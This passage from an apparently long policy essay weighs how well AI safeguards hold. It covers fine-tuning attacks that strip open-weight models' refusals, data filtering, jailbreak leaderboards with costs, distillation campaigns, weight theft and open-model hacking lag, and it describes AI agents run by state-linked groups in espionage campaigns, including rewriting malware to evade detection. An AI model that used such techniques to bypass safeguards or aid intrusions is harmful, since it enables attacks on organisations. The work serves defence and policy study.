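OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology without advancing the frontier, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the model. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because their specialist data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

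The test's results will also become outdated, because methods for getting more out of the weights published in August 2025 will keep improving. An attacker in 2027 could use the same file with better training techniques, better software for running it as an agent, and practice material written by a much stronger model. Even careful testing in 2025 could not cover techniques that had not yet been invented. Casper and colleagues note that modest fine-tuning and longer reasoning have already lifted some models well above their advertised abilities.

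Few attackers will bother to improve an old model if much stronger open-weight models have since been released. The gap in the test is more serious for a model that is well ahead of the alternatives at release, since attackers would have good reason to keep working on it.

Despite these limits, the study is much more informative than a refusal rate, and surprisingly few developers have copied it. Casper and colleagues know of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer reported such a test before release.

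### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers have tried to make fine-tuning less effective. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during training, sees which changes bring the harmful behaviour back, and adjusts the weights so that the same attack works less well. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of harmless text alone. Unlearning methods aim to delete particular knowledge from a trained model.

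Developers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when others attack them, and many fail within dozens. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. The few defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent in general.

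One reason may be that each defence trains against a narrow set of attacks, and the next attacker uses a different one. Casper and colleagues think training against a wider range could help, but they also raise the possibility that methods applied after pretraining can never fully remove some kinds of knowledge. Researchers have also tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, but O'Brien and colleagues had trouble making this work at scale.

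### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Prompting can't make a model reveal information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed only in how much biology the researchers had filtered out of their training text.

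The filter's first stage checked each document against a list of terms common in texts about dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest as harmless or not. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, including many harmless ones. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

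The researchers measured the effect with a harmless, public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on it, but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand.

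Filtering gave much weaker protection when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, because the model could still use what it was given. Anyone who downloads the weights can attach a search tool that supplies such information automatically. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone. But none of the defences in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

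A search tool may not fully make up for the knowledge a filtered model lacks. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, because they know what to look for and which results to distrust. Unfiltered models could have a similar advantage over filtered ones, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models. If so, filtering would matter more for long, difficult projects than the multiple-choice results suggest.

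Filtering gave less encouraging results in a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several other biology collections. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in that way. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that results depend on how a developer filters. The model can also presumably learn most of the facts in a halved collection from the half that remains. OpenAI's researchers suggested that if cutting the data made little difference, attackers may gain little by adding it back.

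### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 10,000-step fine-tuning attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about ten hours on a single rented chip and costs roughly $50. They assume that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model and already has suitable text, which may be the harder part.

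Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, though, and predictions for some others barely changed.

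The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viruses, which restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The one hopeful sign was that bigger models were harder to restore, with a 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million weights to 3 billion, raising the computing needed by a factor of between 30 and 80.

Kimi K3, a model people would really want to misuse, uses about 15 times as many weights for each token as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If the cost of an attack rises in proportion to size, the $50 attack would cost $750 on Kimi K3. If it rises as steeply as it did in the protein models, the attack would cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000. These are rough guesses from much smaller models, and they leave out the difficulty of fine-tuning across many chips. But they are in the same range as what Anthropic paid to remove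 GLM-5.3's refusals, so filtering alone may not make an attack too expensive for a determined group.

A newer method might raise the attacker's cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to predict medical text worse, the reverse of normal training. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo the protection as after filtering alone. If the same factor held for a model the size of Kimi K3, the guess above would rise to something like $15,000 to $60,000. That would stop most amateurs, though probably not an organised gang or a government. The larger models in the study also lost less of their other knowledge for a given amount of protection.

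Other researchers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a single training run could then produce two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. That would fit well with trusted access if the removed knowledge proved hard to restore.

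### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is specialist knowledge, most of which appears in specialist documents. A developer can remove many of these documents from the training data without making the model worse at writing emails or fixing software. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and much less well on narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

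Hacking is harder to filter out of training data because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Programmers find security flaws the same way they fix ordinary bugs, by reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend. A filter could remove manuals on breaking into systems, but the model would still learn from millions of programs, bug reports and corrections. If the developer removed those too, the model would be safer but couldn't program, and few customers would want it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

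OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is consistent with this. If poor planning and clumsy tool use limited the model more than ignorance of hacking did, then hacking skill will tend to rise as developers improve planning and tool use for all users. Moonshot AI's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore an interesting test, but what worked for virology may not work for hacking. The two newer studies provide little evidence on this question, since one covered proteins and the other medicine.

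Filtering also has practical problems in any field. Bengio and colleagues list the expense of searching enormous datasets, mistakes by the filters, and damage to the quality of the remaining data. A developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. Tse and colleagues add that nobody can yet reliably tell which training data produces which ability. They still consider filtering one of the most durable protections, but want developers to combine it with others.

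### A test that could settle it

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, the useful question is whether undoing them would cost an attacker more than the blocked ability is worth. Nobody has answered that for a model near the frontier, because the experiments on durable safeguards have used models hundreds of times smaller.

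A convincing experiment would start with two large models that differ only in their protection. Independent teams would get the protected model's weights, a realistic budget and permission to combine any methods, including search tools. The organisers would record how much money, time and expertise the teams needed to make it match the unprotected model. They would also check that the protected model was still good at legitimate work. If the protection was against hacking, for example, the model should still write and repair software as well as the unprotected one. They would repeat the contest a year or two later, allowing any new techniques.

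If skilled teams with a million dollars kept failing to restore a blocked ability, or found it easier to get that ability from another source, developers would have a good reason to publish weights that they now hold back. If one team succeeded for a few thousand dollars, the safeguard would have failed to stop serious attackers, even if it still stopped casual ones. The results so far are closer to this second outcome, but they come from small models. Restoring the ability costs more in larger models, which leaves some room for safeguards to hold, at least in biology.

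## How well an API gate holds against misuse, copying and theft

Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. Keeping a model behind an API is worth the drawbacks only if getting around the gate is much harder than removing those refusals was. People can try to get harmful help through the API, train another model on its answers, or steal the weights. The evidence on misuse through the API is now fairly good, but the evidence on theft is thin, partly because successful thieves have strong reasons to hide what they did.

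### The layers of an API gate

A request to a well-defended API goes through several checks. The developer may ask a new customer for a working payment card or proof of identity. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, reads each request and can block it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its training. Another classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Monitoring software looks for patterns across many requests, and staff can investigate and ban the accounts behind them.

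If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% would get past all three. In practice the figure is higher, because a disguise that gets past one layer often gets past the next, though it helps if the layers check different things.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. They use it to generate many artificial requests and answers, both harmful and harmless, and train input and output classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and retrain. The output classifier stops many common jailbreaks by itself, and the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

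The researchers were most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field instead of just one, because somebody planning an attack usually needs answers to many questions. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version and found no universal jailbreak. In automated tests of a later version, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse a further 0.38% of ordinary customers' requests. A participant in a public contest in February 2025 still found a universal jailbreak within a week.

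*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a more efficient successor. Its classifiers check each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless by itself. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The system also applies simple classifiers to the model's internal activations. Together these changes reduce computation to a fortieth of what a simpler version used to check every exchange in full. The system refused 0.05% of real customers' requests. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

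Even at a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, a block is poor evidence against a customer. If a service handles a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier catches nine, it will also block about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be dangerous. The developer can't reasonably ban people for a single block, so monitoring has to look for patterns over time. The problem is probably worse for filters against hacking, because defenders' requests look much like attackers'.

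### What outside testers got through

By late 2025, experts at the British government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to jailbreak another released six months later.

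The protection varied widely between kinds of misuse and between models. On one model, the experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. They took 20 minutes to defeat the safeguards on an open-weight model and five hours on a well-defended closed one, though some closed models were about as easy as the open one. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

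Five hours is not long for an organised group with the right expert, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and the developer can fix the weakness after learning of it. The figure also covers only finding the jailbreak. An attacker then has to use it, possibly for weeks, without the people who monitor accounts noticing.

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared four closed models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each model. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

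| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the experts' combinations worked on Grok. For hacking alone, finding a universal jailbreak for it cost only about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. Grok and Google's model are both closed, but in July their gates did little to stop someone who knew their weaknesses. FAR.AI notes that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. Google and Grok's developer could therefore fix these weaknesses.

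The $14,000 figure is a statistical minimum, because nobody broke the two stronger models in this test. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 would succeed. That limit on the success rate gives the least an attacker should expect to spend on attempts of the same kind. A cleverer method might cost less.

Timm and colleagues did not test jailbreaks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. That may be why two models passed their test even though the British institute's experts had previously beaten every system they tried. A month earlier, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic then strengthened.

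Differences between companies' safeguards matter because an attacker refused by the best-defended model can try others, and a weaker gate may be enough. An attacker who has to use a less capable model is at a disadvantage, but the public gets the full benefit of strong safeguards only if every model capable enough for the attack has them.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Tests like these can't show how quickly a developer notices an attacker who has got through. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents one such case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the practical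 work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a system or taking data out of it. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Claude's refusal training failed because the operators lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Monitoring worked better because it covered the whole operation, and the sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

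If the group had run an equally capable open-weight model on its own servers, no developer would have had these records. The targets might still have noticed intruders in their own networks, especially as the group mostly used common hacking tools, but each would have seen only its own part of the campaign. Anthropic could connect attacks on organisations in several countries, tell some of them what had happened, and cut off the group's access to the model during the campaign.

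The gate nevertheless failed to prevent the first break-ins. Anthropic didn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. Anthropic can monitor only its own service, and a banned group can open new accounts or move to another model. The case is public because monitoring worked, so it isn't evidence of how often monitoring fails. The Addis Ababa hacker's case, by contrast, came to light through the hacker's own files.

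Anthropic found more such operations over the following year. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies who used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, the group's AI agents rewrote them until it no longer detected them. In another case, criminals stole a customer's API key, the code that identifies its account, and used it to access Claude for about three weeks. Identity checks do little against a stolen key until somebody notices unusual activity on the customer's account.

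None of these hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says those models have safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for attacks, which may well be the reason. Criminals may also have preferred older models because they were cheaper, or some misuse of the newer ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival may be able to copy a closed model's abilities without access to its weights, because every answer contains a little information about the model and anyone who pays can get answers through the API.

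In principle, an API's responses can reveal some of the model's weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table of weights to score every possible next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed this table, up to a mathematical transformation, from score information that some APIs returned. For two small OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs.

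The leak was real but limited. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens and uses 10,000 internal numbers at its last step, the leaked table has a billion weights. That is a thousandth of a trillion-weight model, and it is useless without the rest. Nobody has published a way to recover a whole frontier model with this kind of attack.

Distillation is less exact but much more useful. A company collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to respond in the same way. The company then doesn't have to work out for itself how to produce the teacher's skill. Written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how the teacher reached an answer. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but its use on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

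Similar accusations go back several years. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but later, in July 2026, he played down such claims as unproven.

Anthropic alleged much larger campaigns in September 2026. It blamed seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them, counted in exchanges (one request and its answer).

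| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

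Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. According to Anthropic, the companies got access through resellers that set up thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That's fewer than 900 a day per account on average, which may look normal for a customer that uses Claude to write software all day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

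Some companies also allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. Some of the requests contained confidential material, including live passwords from large Chinese companies. If the allegation is true, customers who ran their own downloaded copy of Kimi avoided this, which is a point in favour of open weights.

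Anthropic has responded by looking for groups of linked accounts, asking suspicious customers for proof of identity, and showing only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The clearest sign of success is that Z.ai reportedly tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 and gave up because of the safeguards. But Z.ai then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. As with misuse, strong safeguards at one company achieved less because another company's were easier to get past.

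A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic also says its experiments show that distillation can make a student better at dangerous tasks even when few of the training exchanges involve those tasks, because general reasoning carries over. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can download some of the capabilities that the teacher's developer kept behind its API.

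### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted by CyberScoop).

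China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to a translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. It accused the US of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes the Foreign Ministry attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

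The ministry is right that distillation is common, but it didn't address the alleged fake accounts and stolen cards, the most serious part of the accusation. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds, because Chinese developers publish their weights and some, such as DeepSeek, allow others to build on them. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures.

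Even if all the figures are correct, they don't measure how much the student models learned. In an April memo, the White House predicted that companies relying on distillation would struggle as American developers got better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, better gates should slow the Chinese companies noticeably. If their models keep improving at the same rate after Anthropic and others have closed most of the routes, distillation probably mattered less than the agencies think.

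### Stolen weights

Distillation gives a rival an imperfect copy, but a thief who takes the weights has the model itself and can run it without filters, monitoring or bans. The only other secret the thief needs is the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The research organisation RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much smaller and more people have to know it (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024).

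Theft of a model's weights has most of the dangers of an open release and almost none of the benefits. Researchers, hospitals and security teams gain nothing when a gang or a foreign government steals the weights, and they may not know to prepare for attacks. Theft is less dangerous than open release mainly because the thief may keep the model to itself, which would leave fewer attackers with access.

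The possibility of theft weakens the case for gating, but an API gate can still be worth having if the harm it might prevent is large enough. In the invented example used earlier, gating a harmless model lost 5 units of value and gating a dangerous one prevented 90 units of harm, so publication was the better choice only if the model had less than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If there is a 50% chance that somebody steals the weights, and theft does as much harm as publication, gating a dangerous model prevents only 45 units of harm on average and the threshold rises to 10%. With a 90% chance of theft, it rises to about 36%.

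RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking employees to armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
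| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The huge size of model files gives developers one advantage against theft. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If a company kept a similar model on machines that could send out only 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about two weeks, and somebody might notice. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so the limit need not affect customers much.

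The know-how behind a model has no such protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation. A rival would still have to train its own model, but perhaps at a lower cost.

### What developers claim, and what has leaked

Companies rarely state their security level. In *Security*, a FAR.AI talk on protecting weights, the speaker had to estimate it because nobody had published it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which should stop gangs but probably not a determined state. This fits the stronger protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which aimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety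 framework recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but these recommendations don't show what the company has achieved.

Reaching SL5 would take much more work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first drafted in 2026, is meant to defend against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

Good security has become more important as AI companies have changed their safety arguments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say that their models weren't capable enough to help much with biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that these companies then began to say their strongest models might give significant help. Their claim that the models are safe to offer therefore depends on both stopping misuse through the API and keeping the weights from extremists.

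RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are little evidence of how secure weights are when they never leave a company's servers. They are better evidence that developers should give trusted users access without giving them the weights.

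In the best-known recent breach, in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The breach is embarrassing because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to offer to the public. But a developer can shut out people who only send requests to a model, which it cannot do once they have taken the weights.

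No theft from a leading developer's servers has been publicly confirmed, but that is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most sophisticated intruders go unnoticed for years. Several national security experts told its researchers that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-equipped states.

### Evidence that would measure the gates

Jailbreak tests would be more informative if independent teams could adapt their attacks and had to complete a realistic project while the developer's monitoring was switched on. The organisers would pay some teams to behave like criminals on ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring staff, and record how far each team got before it was banned. The teams would use simulated targets and harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Repeating the test on every model above a certain level of ability would show how much protection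 the weakest gate provides.

Outsiders could also estimate how much real misuse developers miss. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 80 serious campaigns in a year, and police and victims separately uncover 20 that used the same model. If 10 of those 20 are already on the developer's list, monitoring catches about half of all campaigns, which puts the estimated total at around 160. The real total may be higher, because careless attackers are easy for everyone to find and so tend to appear on both lists. Even this rough estimate would require developers to let a trusted body compare their lists with police records.

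For distillation, the most useful experiment would be to train several copies of the same model, adding a different number of a stronger model's answers to each copy's training data. If a million exchanges produced most of the improvement, a gate that cut a campaign from 150 million exchanges to 15 million would achieve very little. Anthropic says it has seen large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, and publishing its figures would help others judge how strict a gate has to be.

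Weight security is the hardest to measure, because a failed attempt to steal the weights may only mean that the testers were less skilled than a foreign intelligence service. A government could still have its own best hackers try, with the company's consent, and publish the level of attacker that the company withstood. A legal duty to report thefts would also help. Critics would find it hard to argue that the weights will get out anyway if developers repeatedly withstood teams working at SL4. But if a team with a gang's budget reached the weights, the developer's promise to keep a dangerous model behind an API would mean little until it fixed the problem.

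## How much time an API gate buys

Even if nobody breaks through an API gate, it protects the public only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers can then download a model with the same abilities, so the gate delays the spread of those abilities rather than preventing it. Researchers have measured this delay fairly well for hacking, but there is much less evidence of what defenders achieved with the extra time.

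To measure capability lag, researchers take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* points out that this method can overstate the lag. The first model to reach a given score often does so partly by luck, and most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so there are more chances for a closed model to score high by chance.

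The post also discusses which date to assign to a lag. In one of its examples, DeepSeek's R1 matched a score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview first reached it in September 2024. Nobody could have known that September how long OpenAI's lead would last. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to gate a model today needs to know the next lag but can only measure earlier ones.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

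The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security background, while the eight hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

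The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker started with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

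AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. V4-Pro had a longer lag on the simulated network.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. The practical lag could therefore be shorter than the measured one, though extra runs help little if the model always gets stuck in the same place.

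AISI lists several limits to its tests:

- The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.
- AISI has only a few such networks, so it considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.
- It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and so probably underestimated them slightly.
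- The results cover only hacking.

AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. That question mattered most to defenders, and Z.ai largely answered it within weeks.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The American institute CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 and likewise found its hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It found a longer lag of about six months in the model's overall abilities. Estimates from Epoch AI and Barry show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI finds an average general lag of four months since January 2026, while Barry measures six to seven months for hacking. The choice of tests affects these estimates, so a difference of a month or two means little.

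CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can, with partial credit for progress. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 the same way, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5.

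| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Weights, June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Weights, July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public API | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Public API | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights, August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
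| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted partners, April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners, June 2026 | 78% | Z.ai |

The institutes switched off the American models' filters for these tests. Z.ai may have used a different set-up, and the institutes' own results vary a little, with GLM-5.2 scoring 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody.

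Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found in September that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

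The lag also depends on which part of hacking researchers measure. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that this beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure there was no lag. But GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai said the model completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

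### What defenders did with the Mythos head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to it through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. It extended the programme to about 150 more on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. In Anthropic's test of how well models build exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

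On that measure, the first partners had a little under five months before an equally capable model was free to download, and later partners had less than three. Their head start over people who could jailbreak a closed model may have been even shorter, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

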